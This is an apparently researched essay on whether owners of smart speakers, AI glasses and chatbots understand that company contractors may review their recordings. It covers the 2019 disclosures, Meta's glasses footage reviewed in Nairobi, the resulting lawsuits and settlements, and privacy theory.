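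Only 48.3% of the owners knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, which was the default in early 2019. Of the others, 41.4% of owners thought recordings were kept temporarily, 4.3% thought they were not kept at all, and the rest were unsure. Even a perfectly random sample of 116 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this one probably leaned towards people comfortable with technology, who might be expected to know more. Many owners who learned that storage was permanent disliked it. They considered it unacceptable for 47.4% of their recordings, but considered keeping a clip for one week acceptable for 90.8%. Retention rules have changed since, so these figures describe only what owners knew then.

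Some people never see a notice because somebody else set up the device. In the summer of 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary about the speaker for a week, then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it. Two of the users had left the setup to a spouse. Three had received the speaker as a gift, and two early adopters had bought one on impulse without fully understanding what it was.

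The interviews also suggest that few users were looking for privacy information. All 17 participants had thought carefully about where to put the speaker, and 15 had put one in the busiest part of the home, but nobody mentioned privacy as a reason. Participants rarely used the mute button or the list of past recordings. A sample of 17 people around one American university town cannot show how common this is, but the diaries and home visits make it more believable than survey answers would. The researchers also kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material, so the study did not mainly attract people who already worried about it.

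Smart glasses are harder to follow because the information is spread over more documents. Besides the voice notice, Meta has a supplemental privacy policy for its headsets and glasses, in effect from 21 October 2025, which adds to its main privacy policy and refers readers to further notices on particular features (Meta, 2025). The terms of service for Meta AI contain more information about data. The British version of the supplement changed again on 12 October 2026 (Meta, 2026), so someone who bought glasses in London that September and read it then would have had to reread it within weeks.

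Buyers may ask the shop assistant about privacy, and Sunglass Hut's 2026 document *Privacy on Meta AI glasses* gives staff suggested answers. The answer on whether moderators see what the glasses capture is fairly candid. It says that contractors sometimes review what users share with Meta AI, and that Meta filters the data to protect people's privacy. The top of the document advises staff to acknowledge the customer's concern honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED", the glasses' recording light. None of the answers mentions that Meta stores voice recordings by default. A customer who doesn't ask about reviewers may hear about the light but leave without learning that contractors sometimes review what users share.

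A company can also announce a change to people who already own the product. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) reports that on 29 April 2025 Meta emailed owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to say that AI features would now be on by default and that it would store their "Hey Meta" recordings with no way to opt out. An email reaches owners without their having to look for it, but it is easy to miss among other mail, and it arrives after they have paid for the glasses. Owners of Meta's older Ray-Ban Stories had more control, because under the July 2025 notice they could still turn off storage and keep using voice commands.

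If a company discloses a practice only where most users will not see it, the disclosure has still failed. The company can prove that it published the information, but most of its customers know no more than they would have without it.

### Seen but not understood

*Examining Canadian Smart Home Technology Users' Perceptions of Privacy, Risks, Safety* (Di Nallo, Chu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 881 smart home device users, conducted in March and April 2023. Of the 572 who used smart speakers, 548 (95.8%) said they had read the device's terms and conditions, but 485 (84.8%) said they did not believe that the speaker collected personal information.

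Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, at least 461 people, or 81% of the speaker users, must have given both answers. Anyone who had read Amazon's or Google's terms attentively would have learned that the speaker sends recordings to the company. So either the terms failed to inform most of the people who read them, or many people who said they had read the terms had only scrolled through and accepted them. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth, because people know they are supposed to read terms and are inclined to say they did when asked. Di Nallo and colleagues call the high rate of reported reading unexpected, since earlier research found that internet users tend not to read terms, and they suggest that their respondents' education may have played a part. Education might explain why people read the terms, but it makes it more puzzling that so many were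 wrong about the recordings.

Some respondents may have thought "personal information" meant things like a name, an address or a bank number, and not a recorded request for the weather. This would also help explain another odd result. 522 of the speaker users (91.3%) took steps to protect their privacy, most often by avoiding sensitive conversations near the speaker, and at least three-quarters of the speaker users must have done so while believing that the speaker collected nothing personal. Perhaps they were worried about eavesdropping rather than data collection.

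The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers recruited through their university, a network for research on ageing, and social media, and offered a prize draw for gift cards, yet 93% of respondents were under 40. The team discarded 278 of 1,529 responses for duplicate or invalid contact details, which suggests that some people mainly wanted the prize, and a few of them may remain in the sample. Careless answers are common in online surveys. *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 British survey that excluded 353 of the 1,277 people who had signed up because they failed attention checks. The Canadian percentages are therefore weak evidence about Canadians in general, but better evidence that a company should not treat a customer's statement that she has read the terms as proof that she knows what is in them.

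The companies' wording makes some misunderstandings likely. Apple describes the opt-in setting as letting it store and review "what you say to Siri". A reader could reasonably conclude that the setting does not cover a couple's argument that wakes a HomePod by mistake, since neither person was talking to Siri. Apple does not mention accidental activation in either notice. Amazon's shorter help page says that the company stores and receives no audio "unless the device detects the wake word". That is accurate, but most readers would not consider that the device can mistakenly detect a word nobody said.

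Amazon's longer page explains "false wakes" under question 6 and human review eight questions later, but neither answer states whether people may hear the false wakes, so readers have to infer this. Google and Meta make the connection clearer. Google warns that a noise resembling "Hey Google" can activate Gemini, and it lists reducing unintended activations among the reasons for human review. Meta states that it stores recordings even when the owner activated the glasses by accident, and that within 90 days it deletes those its systems recognise as accidental. Accidental recordings are common enough for this to matter. Malkin's participants classed more than a tenth of their stored recordings as unintended, even after the extension had filtered out those that Amazon and Google had recognised as mistakes.

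Users often worry about whether the speaker records everything. Lau and colleagues found that many people, users and non-users alike, thought it did not, because storing and analysing all that sound would take too much space and computing power, and because nobody would want to listen to someone as uninteresting as them. One user assumed that it did record everything and accepted this. The laboratory tests of 2020 found no evidence of constant recording. But the reasons people gave don't rule out a short accidental clip reaching a reviewer, which costs the company very little and can happen whether or not anyone finds the owner interesting. The first question on Amazon's help page is also about constant recording, so an owner with this worry gets a true and reassuring answer and may not read on to question nine.

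Vaguely stated purposes cause a similar problem. Malkin and colleagues asked owners what it would mean if the company said it used recordings to "improve the device's performance, functions, or services". Most people mentioned uses such as analytics, better models and better recognition of different voices, and four thought it was a euphemism for advertising. These are sensible guesses, but the researchers do not report anyone guessing that an employee would listen to the recordings.

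The phrase "extremely small sample" is also easy to misread. It describes the share of recordings that people review, but an owner may take it as the chance that anyone will ever hear her. If her speaker stores one accidental clip a day, the chance that someone reviews at least one of them within a year is about half, even at Google's 2019 review rate of 0.2%.

Companies also treat audio and transcripts differently, though the difference may matter less to their customers. Apple keeps transcripts by default but not audio. In its privacy commitment for home devices, Google promises not to use audio recordings to personalise advertising, but says it may use the text of requests to the Google Assistant for that purpose. Malkin and colleagues asked device owners about several uses of their recordings, including advertising, and then about the same uses of the transcripts alone. Owners found it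 unacceptable for the company to use the audio for its own promotional offers in 48.7% of cases, and their answers about transcripts were largely identical to those about audio. A user who reads only Google's promise about recordings could wrongly conclude that Google won't use her words for advertising.

A voice recording can reveal things that the text of a request does not, and few people know this. Researchers can estimate a speaker's age, mood, sleepiness, drunkenness and some illnesses from the way she talks, whatever she is talking about. Kröger and colleagues surveyed 683 British internet users, a sample that matched the adult population up to 69 by age and sex. Participants watched a video of under two minutes explaining these inferences, then said how aware they had been of each one. About half (48.2%) said they had been at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal gender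 and age, compared with 18.7% for physical and mental health. Another 42.5% had never thought about such inferences. Even among participants with a lot of professional experience in computer science, about half had been unaware or only slightly aware of them on average.

Real awareness was probably even lower, since people can easily feel they already knew something that a video has just explained. Some reactions also showed gaps in understanding. Some participants were not worried because they did not own a smart speaker, although nearly all of them owned a phone. Another wrote, "I assume the Internet has protection in place". Among the 151 people who had been at least somewhat interested in using a voice assistant before the video, average interest fell from 3.97 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. They reported this lower interest a few minutes after the warning, and the researchers did not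 check whether anyone stopped using a device.

How much this matters for consent depends on what companies do with the recordings. The accuracy figures come mostly from laboratory studies, and Kröger and colleagues accept that they may not hold in ordinary homes. They cite commercial voice analysis in recruitment and call centres as a sign that companies want to use such methods, but this does not show that any speaker maker diagnoses its customers. A notice cannot list everything someone might one day work out from a voice. But if a company did analyse requests for signs of depression, a notice saying "we use your recordings to improve our services" would leave about four in five of these people unaware that this was possible.

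### Understood but forgotten

Lau, Malkin, Kröger, Di Nallo and their colleagues did not test how much owners remembered of a notice they had once understood, so the evidence for this gap is indirect. In the Canadian survey, 427 of the 572 speaker users (74.7%) said the risks concerned them less than when they first got the device. The users Lau's team studied explored many features in the first weeks and then settled into a few habits, such as alarms and music. Lau's team also cites a study of long-term surveillance at home, in which people who at first changed their behaviour around the sensors grew used to them.

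Owners who worry less about a speaker could still explain exactly what the company does. They may have relaxed because nothing bad has happened, or because they decided the speaker is worth the risk. But many of them probably also think less often about the facts that used to worry them, and nothing about a speaker that has been playing music for two years reminds them that people may review what it records.

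Forgetting does not obviously cancel consent. A patient who agreed to an operation after a careful explanation has still agreed if she cannot recall the details on the day. But an operation happens once, while a speaker goes on recording for years. The owner's right to withdraw is supposed to protect her during that time, but she can use it only if she remembers that she agreed to the recording.

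Apple, for example, asks someone setting up an iPhone whether it may store and review her Siri audio. Her answer also applies to any connected Apple device she later sets up with that phone, if Siri is on. Suppose she agreed in 2024, thinking of the questions she asks while walking to work, and puts a HomePod in her kitchen in 2026. Apple may then also store and review what the HomePod picks up. She can change the setting for the HomePod alone, but she may not remember making the choice.

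Owners' knowledge of a device can also become outdated. A person who learned years ago that Alexa sends nothing to Amazon until it hears the wake word was right about her old speaker. If she now joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on her compatible Echo devices, which lets her continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the device is recording, but she may no longer be looking for it.

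## Human review of recordings: the cases that became public

Most owners learned about human review from journalists. Between April and August 2019, reporters showed that people working for Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook listened to customers' recordings. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Nairobi were watching footage from Meta's smart glasses. The reporters relied on reviewers who risked their jobs by talking, and several of these reviewers had signed confidentiality agreements. Other companies may have run similar programmes that nobody leaked.

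### Amazon

In early 2019, Amazon told Alexa users in an FAQ that it used their requests "to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems". It also advertised that Alexa "lives in the cloud and is always getting smarter". Both statements were true, but few customers would have realized from them that an employee might type out what they had said.

In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to review recordings. The article, which Arkansas Online (2019) reprinted, drew on accounts from seven people who had worked on the programme. Two reviewers in Bucharest said they worked nine hours a day and reviewed as many as 1,000 clips a shift, or about one every 32 seconds. Most of the work was dull. A reviewer in Boston, for example, searched the recordings for "Taylor Swift" and noted that the customer meant the singer. But reviewers also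 heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help, and they sometimes shared amusing clips in an internal chat room. Two reviewers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told that interfering wasn't Amazon's job.

Reviewers had to transcribe a clip even if the smart speaker had activated by mistake. Each transcribed up to 100 such clips a day, about a tenth of a full shift's work.

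Amazon replied that it annotated only "an extremely small sample" of recordings and that reviewers had no direct access to information identifying the customer. A screenshot that Bloomberg saw showed the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number next to the recording. A reviewer could not have found a customer from these alone, but people also say names and addresses aloud. Even a tiny share of everything customers said to Alexa could have been a large number of recordings. At the Bucharest pace, 1,000 of the reviewers would have heard a million clips a day.

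In 2019 Amazon made conflicting statements about whether opting out prevented human review. In April it said that customers who had stopped it from using their recordings to develop new features might still have recordings analysed by hand. Later that year, according to TechCrunch, it said that these customers had already been exempt from human review. Amazon may have changed the rule in between, or one of the statements may have been wrong. Either way, customers who used the setting to keep people from listening could not check whether it worked.

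By August, Amazon had said it would let users opt out of human review, and it added its explanation to the FAQ.

### Google

Google had gone further than Amazon in reassuring people. In a video made by its Dutch office, employees said, "No, you are not being eavesdropped". Google's terms made clear that the company stored what people told its Assistant, but did not mention that anyone might listen to the recordings.

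In July 2019, a worker at a Google subcontractor showed the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS the system that reviewers used. Around a dozen people listened to Dutch recordings, and thousands did the same work worldwide. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* reported that its journalists had heard more than a thousand clips, of which 153 were recorded although nobody had said "Okay Google". (Android Authority gives the figure as 135, probably because two digits were swapped.) The accidental clips included bedroom conversations, arguments and professional phone calls. One reviewer had to describe a recording of a woman in distress and said there were no clear guidelines for such cases.

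Google had replaced usernames with serial numbers, so the company could say that clips were not linked to accounts. The journalists nevertheless found some of the speakers from addresses in the recordings and played the clips back to them. A couple from Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers could also identify people unintentionally, because they used Google or Facebook to look up names and addresses they did not know how to spell.

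Google at first treated the leak as the wrongdoing. In its July post, it wrote that a reviewer had "violated our data security policies" and that it would take action. It said it would look for ways to explain its practices better, but did not apologise or announce a pause in human transcription. In September, Google apologised, writing that it had fallen short in making its use of data easy to understand. It also said it had "immediately paused" human transcription worldwide when it learned of the concerns. SiliconANGLE's *After scrutiny, Google tightens privacy controls around Assistant voice recordings* (2019), however, reports that an investigation by regulators forced Google to suspend the reviews.

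Google asked existing users to confirm the setting for storing audio and added a statement there that people may listen to recordings. It promised to delete most stored audio after a few months and to let owners make their devices less sensitive to sounds resembling "Hey Google". It also promised to get better at keeping accidental recordings away from reviewers, which was harder to do in full. Google already deleted a recording as soon as the Assistant detected that it had been activated by accident, so the accidental clips that reached reviewers were the ones the software had missed.

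### Apple

In January 2019, Apple put up a billboard in Las Vegas that read "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone". If someone asked Siri whether it was always listening, it replied, "I only listen when you're talking to me." Apple's privacy documents said that the company used data to help Siri understand people better, but did not state that humans reviewed some of that data.

The Guardian reported in July that contractors around the world graded a small portion of Siri recordings on whether the customer had meant to activate Siri and whether its answer was appropriate. An anonymous contractor described hearing doctors talking to patients, business deals, apparent drug deals and people having sex. The contractor said most of the accidental recordings came from the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker, the sound of a zip often activated Siri, and a watch could record for 30 seconds.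 Staff could report accidental activations only as technical problems. Reviewers, like those at Amazon and Google, had no clear way to act on what they overheard.

The contractor also said that the recordings came with location, contact details and app data. Apple said that reviewers could not see the customer's Apple ID and that it did not link Siri data to data from its other services. Both accounts could be true, because Siri itself collects details such as names from the customer's contacts, so a recording without an Apple ID can still include information that helps to identify someone.

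Apple told the Guardian that it graded less than 1% of daily Siri activations. Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), published on 28 August, gave the figure as less than 0.2% of requests. Both statements can be true, but they would give a customer very different ideas of her chances of being heard by a reviewer. For a household with one accidental clip a day, the chance that a reviewer hears at least one clip within a year is about 52% at a rate of 0.2% and about 97% at a rate of 1%.

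Apple suspended human grading of Siri recordings and apologised, writing that "we haven't been fully living up to our high ideals". Until then, customers who objected to grading had to turn Siri off. Under the new rules, Apple stopped keeping audio by default, let people opt in to sharing it, and allowed only its own employees to listen. It also said its team would work to delete any recording made by accident, although someone may have to listen to a recording to tell that it was accidental.

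These were the most substantial changes any of the companies made in 2019, and Apple's 2026 notices still included them. But they apply only to audio. Apple continued to use transcripts without asking, so a conversation that a HomePod records by mistake could still reach a reviewer as text.

### Microsoft and Facebook

In August 2019, reporters found that people were reviewing recordings from two services used mainly for conversations between people. One was Microsoft's Skype Translator, which translates calls as people speak. Microsoft stated in its FAQ that "sentences and automatic transcripts are analyzed" to improve its services, but did not say who analysed them.

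Motherboard, a technology news site, obtained recordings, screenshots and internal documents from a Microsoft contractor. The clips were typically five to ten seconds long, and some contained intimate conversations between couples or talk about relationship problems and weight loss. The contractor's job was to choose the best of several machine translations or write a better one. Contractors also heard commands to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, some of which included people's full addresses. Some contractors worked from home.

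Microsoft answered that it removed identifying information, required confidentiality agreements, and "gets customers' permission before collecting and using their voice data". Like the Alder Hey parents, the customers had given permission, but based on a description that left out what they later objected to.

Microsoft then confirmed that staff and vendors might listen, as Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors reportedly listen to Skype phone sex calls* (2019) noted on 15 August. Sophos, a security company, later published an account by a former reviewer who had worked from home in Beijing. He said that Microsoft's contractors received their login details in unencrypted emails, and that everyone who joined in the same year had the same password. By the time Sophos published his account, Microsoft had moved the work to more secure places outside China.

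Facebook's Messenger app had an optional feature that turned voice chats into text. Frier (2019), in *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns*, reported that hundreds of contractors had been checking these transcriptions. Some worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs, where staff could not publicly name Facebook as the client and called it "Prism". Facebook had not told the contractors where the audio came from or why it needed transcribing, and some felt the work was unethical because users did not know about it.

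Facebook's data policy stated that its "systems automatically process content and communications". It mentioned vendors who help analyse how people use Facebook's products, but not people transcribing conversations. Facebook pointed out that the affected users had chosen to have their chats transcribed. The option was off by default, so their choice was clearer than an Echo owner's, but they had agreed only to get a transcript. According to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook has been listening to and transcribing Messenger voice chats* (2019), one person's choice was enough for the whole conversation, so the other person might not have agreed even to that.

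Facebook paused human review after other companies came under scrutiny, more than a week before the story appeared. This suggests it expected its own users to object once they knew. None of the five companies denied that people listened. They defended the practice by citing its purpose, the small sample or the safeguards. They later added explanations that they could have written before reporters contacted them.

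### Meta's glasses and the workers in Nairobi

Meta had disclosed human review by the time reporters examined its smart glasses. Its voice notice of July 2025 mentions "trained reviewers", and its terms for Meta AI, the assistant in the glasses, allow people as well as software to review users' interactions with it. An owner who read these documents closely could have learned about human review, which an Echo owner could not have learned about from any document in early 2019.

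However, Meta marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026). Owners decide when to take a photo, and they can delete photos, videos and voice recordings in Meta's app. But when an owner asks Meta AI about something in front of her, the glasses can send an image to Meta's servers, where the terms permit human review. The Decoder reports that users cannot turn this processing off. They can avoid it only by not using the AI features.

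The slogan and the terms are both defensible if "controlled by you" refers only to the camera button and the delete option. Most buyers would probably take the phrase to mean that they decide who sees their footage. The advertising also reaches more buyers than the terms do.

*Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published their investigation, written with the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, on 27 February 2026 (TechCabal, *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*). The reporters interviewed workers at Sama, a Nairobi company that Meta paid to annotate data. The workers described and labelled the objects in images and videos so that Meta's AI could learn to recognise them. To label a lamp, an annotator has to look at the room around it, and sometimes there were people in the room. Workers described footage of people using the toilet, changing their clothes and having sex,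 and of bank cards. One said, "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies." Another, quoted in Fortune (2026), did not think the people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

Fortune's article in March says such footage reached Nairobi from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder's account, in which users had no way to refuse, fits Meta's own words better. A Meta spokesperson told Hong, "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data", and mentioned no separate choice, so by that description using the assistant is the only opt-in.

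UploadVR explains how images could get there without the owner noticing. After an update, an ordinary question such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" was enough to make the glasses take a picture, so glasses that wake by mistake may capture an image as well as sound. In the United States and Canada, a feature called Live AI can also send video clips while the owner talks continuously with the assistant. UploadVR's explanation is plausible and fits the worker's remark that the people filmed seemed unaware. It is still unclear how much of the intimate footage came from accidents, and how much from owners who had forgotten that Live AI was running or had deliberately shared a video with the assistant.

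Journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT heard the Google clips themselves in 2019 and traced the speakers, whereas the descriptions of the footage from Meta's glasses come from interviews with workers. Several workers gave similar accounts, though, and Meta has not denied that contractors review what users share with its AI. Sunglass Hut acknowledges this review in its guidance for shop staff.

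A Meta spokesperson told Hong that the reviews improve Meta's products, that the company filters the data to help remove identifying information, and that "this works the same way as many other companies". The last point might satisfy the professional standard of disclosure, but it has less force under the reasonable person standard. It is also an odd defence of a product that Meta marketed on its privacy. Workers reportedly saw recognisable faces in some of the footage despite the filtering. Even reliable filtering of faces would do little for someone filmed undressing in her own bedroom, who may care more about being watched than about being identified.

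Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cites the BBC, gives Sama's figure of 1,108 affected workers. The dates alone cannot show whether Meta was punishing Sama because its workers had talked, though the timing raises that suspicion. Human review continued after the contract ended, and Meta was still defending it in September. In 2019, by contrast, Apple and Google responded to their workers' disclosures by changing the choices they gave customers.

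Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, called the allegations "concerning" and said it was writing to Meta for information, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It also said smart glasses "should put users in control and provide for appropriate transparency". Italy's data protection authority had already sent Meta formal questions about how the glasses collect personal data, and members of the European Parliament questioned the practice.

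### The lawsuits over Meta's glasses

Owners of the glasses sued Meta in federal court in California in March 2026, within weeks of the Swedish report. The defendants in the case, *Bartone v. Meta*, include Luxottica, the eyewear company that makes the Ray-Ban and Oakley frames. The plaintiffs argue that the privacy advertising concealed that human reviewers would see their footage. They allege that Meta sent recordings to Sama and used them to train its AI. Hong reports that on 31 August the plaintiffs amended the complaint to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but had appeared in recordings without knowing it.

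The amendment matters legally because owners and bystanders have different arguments. An owner can say that the slogan misled her into buying the glasses. Someone filmed by a stranger's glasses bought nothing and may never have seen the slogan, so she needs a claim that does not depend on a purchase. The amended complaint argues that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to have the recording stored, used to train AI, or inspected by workers overseas. A US court may now have to weigh that argument.

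In September, more than 70 people sued Meta, alleging that it had exposed intimate or sensitive images of them to workers (The News International, *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns*, 2026). MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) mentions a handful of suits by then and reports that Meta was planning a model without a camera. Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping and product-defect claims. He notes that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, which could leave companies paying more of the cost of such suits. In October, another owner sued over the recordings made without "Hey Meta".

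By 6 October, the court had consolidated the litigation over personal footage, and the plaintiffs had proposed a class of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. On 27 November, Levine (2026) still described the claims as only allegations in *Meta Ray-Ban & Oakley AI Glasses Privacy Class Action*. Meta says it disagrees with the claims and will fight them. No court has found that Meta misled anyone.

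### Project Lily

In September 2026, journalists reported on Project Lily, in which contractors rated real conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. People mostly type to ChatGPT, and in a typed chat no microphone can be activated by mistake. Users mean to send every message, but they may not expect a person to read it.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it told new users that its AI trainers might review their conversations and asked them not to share sensitive information. This warning was plainer than anything the five companies had told customers before the 2019 reports. But someone who clicked past it in 2022 may have forgotten it nearly four years later, and by then many people were using chatbots to discuss medical worries, relationship problems and other things they might not tell a friend. A warning that seemed adequate for an experimental chatbot can become inadequate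 as people confide more in it, even if the company changes nothing.

Some smart speaker owners object that the device recorded them when they had not spoken to it, while others object that a person heard a request they meant only for a machine. Better wake-word detection could address the first complaint but not the second. An Echo owner may still mind a stranger hearing her ask about a rash, just as a ChatGPT user may mind a contractor reading her messages.

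### What the companies have paid and admitted

Apple and Google have both agreed to pay to settle class actions over false activations. Apple's case, *Lopez v. Apple*, began in August 2019, shortly after the Guardian's report. The $95 million settlement, equal to about nine hours of Apple's profit at its 2024 rate, became public in January 2025. It covered people in the United States who had owned Siri devices between September 2014 and December 2024, and offered them up to $20 a device for up to five devices. Claimants had to declare under oath that Siri had activated by accident during a conversation they meant to keep private. That would have excluded people who never noticed the activation, who were perhaps the most in need of protection. Claims closed in July 2025. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019.

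Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle a similar suit over its Assistant, subject to approval by a federal judge in San Jose, California. The plaintiffs said their devices had recorded them without a wake word and that Google had used the recordings for purposes such as advertising.

Amazon has paid mainly to settle with regulators. In 2023, it agreed to a $25 million penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long and undermining parents' requests to delete them. Ring, its doorbell and camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million over charges that it let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Alexa owners are separately suing Amazon over accidental recordings, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle allowed them to proceed as a nationwide class.

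None of these settlements included an admission of wrongdoing. Apple denied the claims and said that it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles. Google and Amazon also denied breaking the law. Apple and Google had admitted more in 2019, when they conceded that they had fallen short of their standards, but Google apologized for how it had explained the reviews, not for having people listen. Because Apple and Google settled, no jury decided whether a customer who accepts a voice assistant's terms has also consented to the recordings it makes by mistake.

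### What each company had disclosed

The table shows what customers could have read before each case became public.

| Case | What the company had disclosed | Where | Human reviewers mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa, April 2019 | It trains its software on requests | FAQ | No |
| Google Assistant, July 2019 | It stores recordings | Terms and conditions | No |
| Apple Siri, July 2019 | It uses data to help Siri understand people | Privacy documents | No |
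| Microsoft Skype Translator and Cortana, August 2019 | It uses voice data to improve its services | FAQ and product documentation | No |
| Facebook Messenger, August 2019 | Its systems process communications, and vendors support its business | Data policy | No |
| Meta glasses, February 2026 | Reviewers process voice data, and people may review interactions with Meta AI | Voice notice and Meta AI terms | Yes, but not in the privacy slogan |
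| ChatGPT, September 2026 | AI trainers may review conversations | Warning to new users at the 2022 launch | Yes |

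## Why people react strongly when they learn that humans listen

Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had all told customers that their data helped to improve the companies' services. A careful owner might have guessed that this work involved people. Yet when reporters revealed in 2019 that it did, the reaction was strong enough for Apple and Google to suspend human review and apologise within three months. There are four main explanations for this reaction, and they predict different things.

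One explanation is that owners expected only software to be listening. If so, how shocked they are should depend on what they believed beforehand, and someone who had always assumed that people listened should feel no shock.

Another reason people react strongly is that the recordings reached someone who, by ordinary social norms, should not have had them. People can reasonably object to this even if they expected it, just as a traveller who expects pickpockets in a crowded station has every right to object when one takes her wallet.

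The reaction could also be anger at a broken promise. Apple had advertised that what happens on an iPhone stays there, and Meta sold its glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". If this explanation is right, people object more to being misled than to the listening itself.

Finally, people may dislike having a stranger hear them. Someone might happily dictate her diary to a transcription program but refuse to dictate it to a typist, even if the typist is honest and she has known about him from the start.

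| Explanation | If the company had told owners plainly beforehand | If only software had analysed the clip | If the company had never advertised privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated expectation | Little reaction | Little reaction, since most owners expect software | The same reaction |
| Breach of social norms | Less reaction if owners had agreed, but not if they had merely read about it | Depends on what the company did with the results | The same reaction |
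| Broken promise | Little reaction | A reaction if the promise ruled this out too | Little reaction |
| Aversion to a human listener | A similar reaction | Little reaction | The same reaction |

A Siri owner in July 2019 could have had all four reasons to react strongly, so the exposures are a poor test of which reasons mattered. ChatGPT in 2026 is a better test because OpenAI had warned its users, but those who had forgotten the warning could still have been surprised.

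### Contextual integrity

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is respected when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. For example, a patient can tell a doctor something very private without losing any privacy. *Privacy and smart speakers* (Lutz and Newlands, 2021) illustrates two kinds of norm from the 2004 version of the theory. A teacher who asks students about their sexual orientation breaks a norm of appropriateness, which governs what information belongs in a setting. A doctor who tells a patient's neighbour about the patient's illness breaks a norm of flow, which governs who may pass information to whom.

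In 2010 Nissenbaum identified five parameters that describe any flow of information: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality or free choice). The table compares an ordinary request with a clip that a bedroom speaker records by mistake and the company sends to a contractor.

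| Parameter | A question about the weather | The bedroom clip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The owner | The owner and her partner |
| Sender | The owner, who chooses to speak to the device | The device, which has activated by mistake |
| Recipient | The company's software | A contractor |
| Type of information | A request | Intimate conversation |
| Terms of transfer | The owner asks, and the company uses the recording to answer | The couple do not know, and the company uses the recording to improve its detector |

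Changing the parameters one at a time shows which matter most. Suppose the couple tell a therapist everything on the clip. The information is just as intimate and the therapist may be a stranger, but they chose to tell her and she owes them confidentiality. Some of the contractors in 2019 had also signed confidentiality agreements, but with their employers. Those agreements protected the couple's secrets, but they also discouraged reviewers from telling customers that the review programme existed.

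Suppose instead that the owner had switched on a setting labelled "people may listen to clips recorded by mistake". The contractor would hear the same words, but under different terms. The flow of information would probably now fit the norms for the owner, though her partner may never have seen the setting.

The theory is harder to apply to a new product because people have not yet settled on norms for it. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) tried to measure these norms in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. They combined devices, recipients and conditions into 3,840 information flows and asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable these were. According to Lutz and Newlands, respondents found flows to anyone outside the home "generally unacceptable unless the device owner has specifically granted consent". Consent and emergencies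 raised acceptability the most. The least acceptable recipients included government intelligence agencies and internet service providers.

These results predate the 2019 exposures and suggest that the norm already existed when companies broke it. They also explain how someone can accept the terms and still feel wronged. She agreed to let her data be used to "improve our services," but she did not give the specific consent that would have made the flow of information acceptable to her.

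### Can software alone invade privacy?

The supposed aversion to human listeners raises an older philosophical question about whether a person loses any privacy when only a machine has access to what she says. The answer affects how much of the companies' conduct needs defending. If software cannot invade privacy, a company that has people review 0.2% of its accidental clips has intruded only on those clips, but if software can, the company may have intruded on all of them.

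In *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, Elliott and Soifer (2022) argue that software alone cannot cause a loss of privacy. On their account, people want privacy because they care how others see them, and they manage this by choosing what to reveal and to whom. They also learn about themselves from how others respond, as when someone tries to be witty and nobody laughs. A "perfect voyeur", who secretly watches a woman and never uses what he learns, does her no practical harm, but he forms a view of her that she had no part in shaping. Elliott and Soifer call this a loss of privacy *per se*. A thief who learns her bank details and empties her account also damages her security, which is a separate interest.

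On this account, only an observer who can form a view of a person threatens her privacy. Most people would mind a neighbour watching them at home much more than they would mind the neighbour's cat, because the neighbour can attach meaning to what she sees. Elliott and Soifer think that AI systems are more like the cat. A company that stores recordings no person ever plays has put people's privacy at risk but has not yet reduced it. They accept that software can do serious damage in other ways. A credit-scoring program, for example, can lead a bank to refuse someone a mortgage without any person thinking badly of her.

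A contractor with headphones is clearly in the neighbour's position, although Elliott and Soifer think anonymity can help. They imagine a modest woman who has to go out in public with only a small towel. She may protect her privacy best by wrapping it around her head, so that onlookers can't tell who she is. Google's serial numbers offered similar but imperfect protection.

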